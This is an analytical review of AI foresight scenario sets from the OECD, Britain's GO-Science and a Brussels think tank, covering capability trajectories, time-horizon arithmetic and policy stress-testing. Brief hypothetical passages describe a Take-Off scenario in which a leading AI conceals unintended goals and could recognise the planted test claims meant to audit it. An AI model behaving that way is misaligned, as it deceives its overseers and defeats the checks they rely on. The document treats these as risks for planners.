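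The experts expected levels of performance in 2030 that matched "slows" and "continues", so their expectations alone would have produced only two scenarios. The two outer scenarios came from the organisers' plan, which makes them close to analyst-generated scenarios, although the experts did not reject them. All nine experts thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range and some included a halt, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

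The experts' agreement is only modest support for the outer futures, because they said they had little confidence in their own predictions, and people in that position will find it hard to call any future implausible. Still, the procedure kept two futures that a group asked to agree on its expectations would probably have dropped.

### Nine capabilities, scored from 1 to 5

The OECD describes AI in each future using its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which 5 means roughly human-level performance. Scores do not change in the "stalls" future, so that column also gives the OECD's assessment of the best systems of late 2024. The other scores are hypothetical.

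| Capability | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

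Metacognition here means that a system can monitor its own reasoning, judge how confident to be and identify relevant information. The scales are coarse enough that language and social interaction score the same under "slows" and "continues", so a regulator who tracked only those two abilities could not tell the two trajectories apart.

The four main futures assume that the capabilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. Eight variants drop this assumption:

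| Variant | Main future | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A. Narrow tool | Stalls | Problem solving rises to 3 |
| B. Simple agents | Stalls | Metacognition rises to 3 |
| C. Simple robots | Slows | Both physical scores rise to 3 |
| D. Socially limited AI | Slows | Social interaction falls to 2 |
| E. Forgetful AI | Continues | Memory and problem solving fall to 3, social interaction to 2 |
| F. Digital-only AI | Continues | Vision falls to 3, both physical scores to 2 |
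| G. Artificial general intelligence | Accelerates | Both physical scores rise to 5 |
| H. Superintelligence | Accelerates | Physical scores rise to 5, all others exceed 5 |

The variants partly answer the complaint about a linear progression, because two systems can be equally advanced overall and still pose different problems. Digital-only AI could disrupt office work while leaving care homes and building sites much as they are. Forgetful AI could finish a long project but would not remember what a client taught it last week. In that variant, social skills are also weaker because they depend on memory, and a system that forgets people cannot maintain relationships with them.

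Nine scales with five levels each allow 1,953,125 (5⁹) combinations. The paper describes twelve profiles, one of which goes beyond the scale. These were chosen by judgement, without working through the combinations systematically, and the paper acknowledges that the set is not exhaustive.

### What would bring each future about

Hobbs and colleagues give each trajectory a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found most of what the existing methods could find. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than exponentially when new methods replaced old ones. Technologies have followed all four trajectories, but these precedents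 don't show which one AI will follow.

Progress to 2030 depends heavily on whether making models larger continues to improve them. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text), against $10 for an updated GPT-4o, yet users of a public comparison site did not prefer it. It did score much higher on many benchmarks, and most users may never ask questions that would show the difference. The OECD paper expects reinforcement learning to bring the fastest gains where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but treats it as uncertain how far those gains will carry over to other tasks.

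Physical limits looked less pressing. According to one estimate cited in the paper, training runs could use 10,000 times as much computing power by 2030 as GPT-4's did. Such a run might draw six gigawatts, almost a third of what all data centres in the United States were using. The evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development was contradictory. In trials at large companies, developers with coding assistants completed tasks at a 26% higher rate, but another trial found that the assistants slowed experienced developers by about 20%.

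The case against a stall was already strong. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Unless investment collapses or governments intervene, progress will stall only if better algorithms, larger models and reinforcement learning all stop helping.

### The arithmetic of slowing and accelerating

The OECD illustrated its four trajectories by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 26 minutes on software tasks at 80% success, and the doubling time was about seven months. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more, to 52 minutes, and stays there. If progress continues at the same pace, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time than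 the one before.

Let d be the length of the first doubling in months, and let each later doubling take r times as long as the previous one. Then n doublings take

S = d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by r gives the same series moved along by one term, so subtracting it removes everything except the two ends: S − rS = d − drⁿ. Dividing by 1 − r gives

S = d(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is 1, the sum is nd, so ten doublings take 70 months if progress continues. They take about 46 months if it accelerates (r = 0.9) and 298 months, nearly 25 years, if it slows (r = 1.3).

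The paper's figures for mid-2030 match eight doublings at the constant rate, which take 56 months. The table shows how far each trajectory gets in that time. The last column starts from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

| Trajectory | Doublings in 56 months | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 52 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Slows | 4.7 | 11 hours | 58 hours |
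| Continues | 8 | 111 hours | 585 hours |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | 8.6 working years | 45 working years |

Hobbs and colleagues write ">1 month" for anything longer than a month, rather than printing anything like the last row. They think the measure is not very informative about capability beyond that point.

The OECD gives the 50% horizon under "continues" as 24 days, which matches 585 hours only if a day has 24 working hours. For a person working normal hours, it is about three and a half months. The OECD's summary of this trajectory mentions tasks that "might take humans a month to complete", so a minister who imagines one employee working for a month is imagining much less work than the extrapolation implies.

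The formula also gives the date by which an accelerating horizon passes every finite length. When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time can never exceed d/(1 − r). With a first doubling of seven months and r = 0.9, the limit is 70 months, so all the doublings occur before June 2031. If the doublings slow instead, there is no such date, and the horizon grows without a ceiling, roughly in proportion to time raised to the power 2.6.

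The finite date depends heavily on the 10%, which the authors call "relatively arbitrary". They report that their accelerated future would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration at all. These years all fit about 20 doublings from August 2025:

| Each doubling shorter by | 20 doublings completed | Horizon passes every finite length |
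|---|---|---|
| 30% | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| 10% | September 2030 | June 2031 |
| 3% | June 2034 | January 2045 |
| 0% | April 2037 | Never |

Twenty doublings turn 26 minutes into more than 200 working years, which amounts to AI being able to do whatever a person can. That is more than nine doublings past one month, the limit the paper sets for trusting the measure. The dates therefore show how sensitive the result is to one assumption, but they are of little use as estimates of when human-level AI will arrive.

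The OECD paper repeats the exercise for six other kinds of task, where the choice of trajectory can matter even more. AI systems could operate a computer through its visual display for tasks of only 1.8 minutes, but that horizon was doubling every four months. By mid-2030 it reaches three hours if progress slows and more than a month if it continues, a gap of at least 240-fold, compared with tenfold for software. The gap is wider because a shorter doubling time fits more doublings into the same period, so a change in the rate compounds more times. Autonomous driving, whose horizon doubled only every 20 months, reaches ten hours in the first case and a day in the second. A government preparing for AI assistants that use ordinary office software therefore faces a much wider range of outcomes than the paper's main chart suggests, because that chart shows only software engineering.

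### Into the International AI Safety Report

The scenarios reached governments quickly through the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which came out on the same day as the OECD paper and ahead of a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report's summary of the future is based on the OECD's work, and the law firm Trowers & Hamlins lists the same four scenarios in an account of the report for its clients. On its page for *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD says its paper "contributed empirical foresight" to the report's safety assessment.

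The Safety Report uses the four trajectories to show governments how uncertain the next few years are, and does not test particular policies against them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary for Australian readers, notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The summary also groups slowing with a plateau, though the two are very different for a regulator because systems would still improve enough to outgrow a rule if progress only slowed.

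The two documents are closely connected, so the appearance of the four futures in both may not be independent confirmation. Bengio chaired the Safety Report and was one of the OECD's nine interviewees, and Hobbs and colleagues thank the report's writing team for discussions and input. Both documents also relied on a doubling time of about seven months. Five days before they appeared, METR published its faster estimate of 131 days.

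### The stall level after four months

A stall at 50% success meant a horizon of about four and a half hours. An annex to the paper gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, which looks like an error for 2:17. That figure would put the stall level at just over seven hours, but the published level is four hours, and both the paper's own table and METR give GPT-5's horizon as 137 minutes (2 hours 17 minutes).

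METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, was already above the stall level when the OECD published, but METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a fifth, enough to bring Opus 4.5 back to around that level. The result for Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart on 20 February, 17 days after the OECD paper appeared, was decisive. Even the bottom of the 95% interval that Cotra reported in early March, 5.3 hours, is above the stall level of four and a half hours. It is below seven hours, however, so the slip in the annex would have changed the conclusion.

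The later measurements also exceed what the other three futures predict. By November 2026 the leading models' horizon was about 40 hours, or a working week. The same formula, applied to the 15 months since GPT-5, gives 8.5 hours if progress slows, 10 if it continues and 11 if it accelerates. Even if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the horizon would have reached only 17 hours. METR has since added longer tasks to its suite, so the old and new figures are not perfectly comparable, but it is hard to attribute a nearly fourfold gap between the measurement and the fastest published curve to that change.

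All four trajectories began with a doubling time of seven months, so they had hardly separated after 15 months. The OECD varied how the pace would change but not the initial pace. A constant doubling time of 131 days would have given a 15-month figure of about 26 hours, much closer to the observed value. The range of trajectories was therefore too narrow for 2026, although it looks very wide by 2030. At November's rate, the horizon would pass the 2030 level for "slows" within about two months and the 2030 level for "continues" around the start of 2028.

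Evidence on the causes also supports the fast end. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues had listed both as reasons to doubt this future. But Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that METR's finding is weaker support than a full account showing that no bottleneck exists.

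### Mathematics as a test

The OECD wrote that AI struggled with problems unlike those in its training data, and some of its experts thought current designs fundamentally limited AI's creativity. If progress stalled, systems in 2030 would manage some university-level mathematics but still struggle with new problems. If progress slowed, they would reach a researcher's level at structured reasoning.

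In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thought brute force very unlikely to have found it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, for which a million-dollar prize had been on offer since 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science (2026) in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

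Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The origin of the ideas is less certain in the Navier–Stokes case. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute does not affect the other two results, which together go well beyond the OECD's description of a stall in 2030. In mathematics, they match or exceed its description of "slows" four years early.

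They do not show that AI has become equally good at everything, since a program can check a proof. In November, Newsroom America and Hong reported much weaker results on work that needs judgement.

Variant A, the narrow tool, comes closest to this pattern. Its examples include coding tools and systems that prove theorems, and its gains do not spread to other work. But it is a variant of a trajectory in which progress stalls, it raises problem solving only from 2 to 3, and it assumes that AI cannot link tasks to reach a larger goal. Thousands of agents working for days on one theorem contradict that assumption. None of the twelve matches the profile that best fits late 2026, in which AI accelerates on work that a program can check and improves more slowly on the rest.

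The OECD had the evidence to write another scenario, in which AI improves quickly at work that is easy to check and more slowly at other work. It expected reinforcement learning to help most where answers were checkable, and its experts predicted rapid gains in mathematics and programming and slower ones in open-ended tasks. But its indicators sort abilities by type, such as language or problem solving. A proof and a choice of research direction both count as problem solving, although a program can check only the proof. Adding a scale for how easily someone can verify the work would have made the missing scenario much easier to see.

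### Whether to discard or revise the set

A set of scenarios is not discredited simply because events have overtaken one of them. "Stalls" assumed that existing methods would stop working at a certain level of capability. AI has passed that level, but the methods could still stop working at a higher one. Hobbs and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Shell's planners revised their surprise-free scenario in a similar way in 1973.

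Applying the paper's rule of one more doubling to November's 40 hours gives a stall at about two working weeks. If AI stops at four-hour tasks, a qualified person can plausibly review each result before anyone uses it, but if it stops at two-week tasks, checking a single result may take days and the regulator has to decide which results to sample. A government that still plans around the published version of "stalls" is preparing for systems that are already behind the frontier.

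But if the OECD can raise the stall level whenever a model passes it, no evidence can ever count against the claim that a stall is near. The four futures are especially vulnerable to this problem because they have no probabilities attached. One remedy is to publish each future with an agreed trigger, an observable event that prompts a review. For "stalls", the trigger could have been a model whose whole 95% interval lay above the stall level. The OECD would then have had to revise the set by early March 2026, about a month after publishing it.

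## The British government's AI 2030 scenarios

Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers and officials on scientific evidence, has produced two sets of AI scenarios. It made the first quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) is dated January 2024 but came out only in April 2025. The second set followed in June 2026. Both sets look ahead to 2030 and vary how fast AI improves, but also who controls it, how safe it is and how widely people use it, which some of the OECD's experts had also wanted.

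### From 32 combinations to 13

The first edition used morphological analysis, in which analysts list every combination of the factors' values. They then compare the values two at a time and discard every combination containing two values that could not both be true in the same world.

GO-Science started with 27 uncertainties from desk research and expert workshops, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties. It gave each of the five two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030:

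| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual gains; AI responds to requests under human oversight | Early human-level AI that acts alone, improves itself and sets its own goals |
| Access | Large technology firms control most systems | Small firms and open-source developers run their own |
| Safety | Safety methods keep pace with AI | Safety methods lag, yet AI runs some critical systems |
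| Use | Few attractive products and a distrustful public | AI is part of many daily activities |
| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 checks to make. Rejecting one pair of outcomes rules out the eight combinations that contain it, since the other three factors can vary in 2³ ways. GO-Science's checks reduced the 32 combinations to 13.

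Checking pairs is no quicker than checking whole combinations on a grid this small, but it saves work on larger grids, such as the one the Centre for Future Generations used for its European scenarios. Six factors scored from 1 to 5 have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of values.

GO-Science's account of its method does not list the pairs of outcomes it rejected, but it does record which outcomes the experts thought fitted together best, which shows how pairs can be checked for consistency. The experts thought high capability, meaning AI that acts alone and improves itself by 2030, fitted best with control by large firms, because better models had needed ever more computing power and data. They thought open access, which would put AI in the hands of small firms and volunteers, fitted best with low capability, because slower progress would give smaller developers time to catch up.

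That makes the pair unusual, but two outcomes contradict each other only if nothing could lead to both. A new design that needs far less computing power could do so, so the pair passes, and it appears in Unpredictable Advanced AI, one of the final five scenarios. In that scenario, a conflict disrupts the supply of chips, open-source developers learn to work with fewer of them, and in the late 2020s they combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents. The large companies need a few weeks to catch up, which is long enough for serious attacks. If the analysts had rejected every pair that the experts found unlikely, they would have lost this scenario and seven other combinations.

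Checking factors in pairs can also miss contradictions among three of them. For example, AI might be very capable and safe, very capable and open to everyone, or open to everyone and safe. But it may be impossible for AI to have all three properties if anyone can remove the safeguards from a very capable model.

### What the vote favoured

Experts then voted on the 13 remaining futures to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Likelihood was not the criterion, so a future that few people expected could still be chosen. The final five included Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, in which a company launches a system that seems to match human intelligence, although some experts thought such outcomes implausible by 2030.

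Choosing scenarios by vote favours futures that interest many people a little over those that interest a few people a lot. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts but does not say how many voted. If 70 people each chose five of the 13 futures, the average future would receive 27 votes. A future chosen only by ten specialists who considered it vital would receive ten and lose. Voting on each future separately also does not ensure that the winners differ from each other. The organisers could have reserved a place for the future that divided the voters most. Without the shortlist or the vote counts, outsiders cannot tell which futures lost.

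GO-Science also included "wildcards", futures it considered possible but unlikely by 2030, which officials could use as shocks to test a plan. There were two for each uncertainty, including the theft of a leading company's models and an AI that improves itself until it surpasses all humans at everything. Less than three years later, the new main set of scenarios included one in which AI improves itself rapidly and outperforms experts at nearly all intellectual work. In the first edition, rapid self-improvement was a danger in the Advanced AI on a Knife Edge scenario but happened only in the wildcard.

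GO-Science deliberately left out largely favourable futures, regardless of the voters' views, because most of its experts believed that reaching one would take government action, which the scenarios were meant to test. The experts' pairings suggest that a favourable future would have been coherent. For example, a world with controlled access, safe systems, wide use and strong cooperation combines four outcomes, which form six pairs, and the experts listed five of those pairs among the best fits. Yet none of the five published futures scored above the midpoint on cooperation.

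The analysts grouped the uncertainties and wrote the narratives from expert input and their own assessments. But GO-Science did not record which futures workshop participants had proposed before the analysts formed the combinations, so readers cannot tell how many scenarios the analysts came up with themselves. Unpredictable Advanced AI is the most likely to have come from them, since it contradicts the experts' pairings on access.

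Members of the public had less influence. A research company showed the finished scenarios to 32 people in three places, who could react to them but not replace any. They preferred AI Disappoints, in which progress is slow, and largely found Unpredictable Advanced AI plausible.

### The 2026 edition

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the five uncertainties under slightly different names and adds a sixth, labour displacement. Peer reviewers prompted changes to the list, and the new uncertainty separates how widely people use AI from whether it replaces workers. GO-Science scores every future from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. High scores mean more capable AI, wider access, better security, wider adoption, more displacement of workers and more cooperation between countries.

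In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI companies lose value in a market correction, and organisations give AI little autonomy. Open Frontier has equally capable AI, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, so both businesses and criminals can adopt them cheaply.

In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people still take part in most tasks and overall unemployment is stable. AI is equally capable in Transformation Economy, but two American companies dominate the market, employers automate whole jobs, and only half of the people replaced find new work. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all intellectual tasks from 2029, and the leading system conceals goals its developers did not intend.

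The table compares these scores with those that GO-Science gave its first set. Where there are two numbers, the older one comes first.

| First edition | 2026 edition | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
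| None | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 5 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Not scored |

Slow Burn's access score is 3 in its own narrative but 2 in the annex that compares the editions. GO-Science says it used the same method as before, but it doesn't describe a new round of elimination or a second vote.

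Augmented Growth is the favourable future that the set had lacked, and GO-Science says it added the story to balance risks and opportunities. To make room, GO-Science merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, because both concerned AI that pursues the wrong goals. The merger kept that theme but dropped the older story's unusual combination of high capability and open access. In the new set, the only future with fully open access has the lowest capability score, as the 2023 experts would have expected.

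The first edition concluded from the now-missing combination that if the best models are open, a law may have to cover anyone who adapts or uses them, as well as the original developer. Regulators can still study part of this problem in Open Frontier, where freely available models can run cyberattacks lasting weeks. But no scenario now covers what would happen if anyone could download AI as powerful as Take-Off's.

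### A higher floor

The two editions use different scales for their scores. In the first, the lowest capability score meant AI that answered requests under human oversight, and the AI Disappoints scenario described systems that still struggled with complex reasoning in 2030. By 2026, GO-Science was reporting that AI already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields, so AI had passed the first edition's lowest level about four years before 2030.

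A score of 1 now means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. In Slow Burn, progress continues for about two more years before it slows. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in cybersecurity and completes tasks in these fields that would take an experienced person days. None of the British scenarios describes a true plateau like the OECD's "stalls" future, in which AI in 2030 would be only a little better than today's.

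The gap matters for any plan that depends on AI improving. Suppose a hospital trust intends to cut its administrative staff in 2029 because it expects AI to handle complicated cases that today's systems can't. Slow Burn would test whether staff and patients accept the new systems, but it would only weakly test whether the technology arrives at all.

GO-Science also lists continued improvement in capability as a key finding across its scenarios, but this is an assumption, because the scale guarantees it. It argues that companies could still find better ways to build AI into products if progress slowed sharply. That is a good reason to expect AI to become more useful, but the hospital needs AI with new abilities.

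So far, the evidence supports the higher floor. By November 2026, METR's time horizon had reached about a working week, which already matches the "days" projected for 2030 in Slow Burn. The lowest capability score is also based on the assumption that AI cannot make scientific breakthroughs by itself, which looks out of date in mathematics. Slow Burn's other limits hold up better. AI remains weak at open-ended tasks, strategy and sensitive judgements, much as Epoch AI found when it gave models its own staff's work. The British scenarios therefore include a distinction that the OECD's twelve profiles lacked, between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement.

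The scenarios are less clear about what counts as the trend "continuing". GO-Science reports that the time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled about every three months, but the same document also gives a doubling time of about seven months. In the two futures where progress continues, AI can complete tasks that take a person a month or longer. Starting from 12 hours, the time horizon for software tasks would reach a working month in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. GO-Science warns that its futures are not extrapolations from one benchmark, but a department needs a stated rate to judge whether progress has slowed.

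### What the design leaves out

GO-Science assigns no probabilities to its five futures. It wants departments to use them as a shared baseline, so that one ministry does not plan for a boom while another plans for mass unemployment. But two ministries can still prepare for different futures from the set without explaining why. Millett's argument for stating such judgements openly applies here.

The scenarios also include no new policy from the British government, so officials can add a policy to each one and ask what difference it makes. This omission makes the scenarios less realistic. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels and ministers do nothing new, although the first edition called it "implausible" that the government would fail to act before 2030. Such a scenario therefore probably overstates the harms that would occur.

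The rule is also hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries and the European Union agree on shared safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, so the scenario appears to include a British policy decision. A team using it to test a proposal for international standards would find part of that proposal already in place.

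GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, because better systems are more reliable and have more uses. Every future with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. GO-Science acknowledges that very capable AI could remain little used if access is restricted or if laws, habits and organisations get in the way. The old set included such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 on capability and 2 on use. Britain in 2026 already leans towards low use, with only about one firm in four using AI and fewer than a third of employees in those firms doing so.

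Without it, departments cannot test their policies against a world where a few laboratories have extremely capable AI systems but most workplaces have changed little. In that world, regulators would get little warning from statistics on jobs and business use, because the danger would be inside the laboratories.

### When a slowdown ends

Slow Burn is the mildest of the 2030 scenarios, but GO-Science warns that slower progress could make later breakthroughs more likely to take institutions by surprise. If current designs reach their limits, companies will look for new ones, and a successful design could have much larger effects than the steady improvements before it. Organisations might use the extra years to prepare or might stop paying attention.

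The story gives some reason to expect the second outcome. Investors lose money, companies cut spending, and less money goes to safety research. The first edition had similarly warned that the slowdown in AI Disappoints could lead policymakers to neglect the issue, though it could also make international agreement easier. It suggested that Britain consider keeping its AI skills and infrastructure during such a slowdown. A regulator could likewise keep a small team that tests new models even when ministers have lost interest.

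Slow Burn's warning of a later breakthrough appears in a short outlook to 2040, after the description of 2030. A department that tests its plan only against conditions in 2030 will find the scenario reassuring and fail to plan for the breakthrough.

### Testing one policy in five futures

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a shock test, they ask what happens if a policy fails, a trend breaks or something unexpected occurs. In a stress test, they place a proposed policy in each of the five futures and work through these questions:

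- Which features of this future would help the policy, and which would hinder it?
- How does its success vary between futures?
- Who gains and who loses?
- What should the department start, stop or change now?
- Which actions would help in more than one future?

In a hypothetical policy, the government lets AI assess disability benefit claims, but an official must review and approve every decision. A hundred officials each handle 20 claims in an eight-hour day, which gives them 24 minutes per claim.

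| Future | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI still needs occasional correction and officials have time to provide it, so the rule works |
| Open Frontier | Cheap AI tools help fraudsters submit convincing false claims, and reviewers cannot tell which evidence is real |
| Augmented Growth | Officials have time, but after years of relying on AI they are losing the skill to notice its mistakes |
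| Transformation Economy | Mass unemployment triples the number of claims while tax revenue falls, leaving eight minutes for each |
| Take-Off | Officials approve recommendations they do not understand, from a system that may be deceiving them |

The rule works well only in Slow Burn and fails in the other scenarios for different reasons. Hiring more officials would help in Transformation Economy but do little in Take-Off. Checking claimants' identities and medical evidence separately would help most in Open Frontier.

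Planting claims with known errors among the real ones, and recording how many the reviewers catch, would help the department in several scenarios. A falling rate would show that reviewers were losing skill, short of time or approving automatically, before many claimants were harmed. The department could agree in advance that if reviewers catch fewer than 80% of planted errors in any month, for example, AI may continue to approve claims but officials must decide every refusal themselves. Claimants would wait longer but would be less likely to lose money through an unnoticed mistake. Even this would not be enough in Take-Off, where a deceptive system might recognise the planted claims.

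A shock test would also check whether the officials could still process claims by hand if a foreign supplier withdrew its model. In the Augmented Growth scenario, many workers struggle when their AI systems fail, so the department would need to keep some staff practised in doing this work manually.

*UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a Global Government Forum news report for public servants, also lists six prompts that GO-Science gives to departments. One is what officials would need to measure to know which future they are moving towards. Neither the prompts nor the stress-test questions explain how to choose when a policy works in three futures and fails badly in two. To make that choice, officials have to supply the probabilities that GO-Science left out.

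### How departments have used the futures

GO-Science says that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are regularly in demand. It does not list the policies or say what changed as a result. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the 2026 edition.

The one use it describes in detail is by the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the new futures to examine its own strategies. Officials assumed AI capability would be high, because they thought the important question was how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI. They then redefined the other factors for health care. For example, adoption now included whether using AI would build British capability or tie hospitals to one supplier's platform.

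The department chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended them further into the future. Officials examined each scenario's effects on the health and care systems, patients, staff and equality. They interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry about whether the scenarios were credible and complete, then coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and revised the scenarios.

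The department adapted the scenarios carefully, and the interviews gave outsiders a chance to point out missing risks. But it left out both futures in which progress slows, and even the full set had no true plateau. The department can therefore use its version to check whether a hospital is unprepared for powerful AI, but not whether it has spent too much preparing for progress that comes late. GO-Science's account of the case explains how the department built its scenarios but does not report any decision that changed as a result.

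## Five futures for European policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations

Between August 2024 and April 2025, staff at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, chose factors, combined them and drafted scenarios, then asked experts to criticise the drafts. GO-Science, by contrast, asked experts which uncertainties mattered before it built its scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre's five scenarios, each with two endings, for officials who must make European AI policy without knowing how capable the systems will become.

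### Nine yes-or-no factors

The staff began with factors that could change a major policy or investment decision. They then dropped those that mattered only through their effect on another factor, such as a blockade of Taiwan, and those that mostly followed from one, such as mass unemployment. The Centre reports 25 factors at the start but lists only 22, of which it kept nine. Each has a yes-or-no definition:

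| Factor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably carries out common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI can speed up all of AI research and development at least threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale harm |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
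| Narrow American lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
| US–China arms race | Both governments run huge projects, for example above $10 billion, to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
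| International agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful models |

Thresholds like these let an official check whether a factor has become true, which is harder with a label such as "high capability". But a near miss counts as a "no". For automated research, that would include METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

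### How many combinations survive

Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The staff used morphological analysis, looking for pairs and triplets of values to discard, and published four rules:

| Discarded combination | Reason given | Removed by this rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less while AI remains limited | 128 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow American lead, no agreement | The two leads contradict each other | 64 |
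| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy | 128 |
| Arms race without automated research | Governments would not give AI enough priority | 128 |

It is easier to count the combinations the rules allow, because the rules overlap and adding up the last column would count some combinations twice. If AI automates research, alignment and the arms race can each take either value, giving four combinations. If it does not, the rules allow only scalable alignment with no arms race, so these three factors have five allowed combinations out of eight. The rules allow seven of the eight combinations for the front-runner, the American lead and the agreement, and three of the four for open models and guardrails. The useful agents factor can take either value, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

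The published rules therefore reduce the set by a factor of about 2.4, to 210 combinations. The staff then used their judgement to reduce those to ten storylines, a further factor of 21.

The rules also favour fast progress. Half of the original 512 combinations include automated research, compared with 168 of the 210 that the rules allow. The staff's judgement partly corrected this, since four of the final ten endings describe slower progress.

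The alignment rule, read literally, would exclude the world of 2025, which had neither automated research nor scalable alignment. The Centre's explanation suggests that its staff stopped tracking alignment in slow futures, which gives the same count.

The front-runner rule has a more serious gap, because an American developer that is behind its Chinese rival also counts as "less than a year ahead" of it. The rule would therefore reject as contradictory a future in which a Chinese company led the world by two years and there was no international agreement, even though that future is coherent. None of the five stories describes it, so European officials cannot use them to explore what dependence on a dominant Chinese supplier would mean.

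### Would governments race over slower AI?

The Centre for Future Generations rejected a scenario with an arms race but no automated research because it thought AI would become a national security priority only if progress was very rapid. In its background paper, it added that if progress slowed, governments would not feel enough urgency to take control of leading laboratories.

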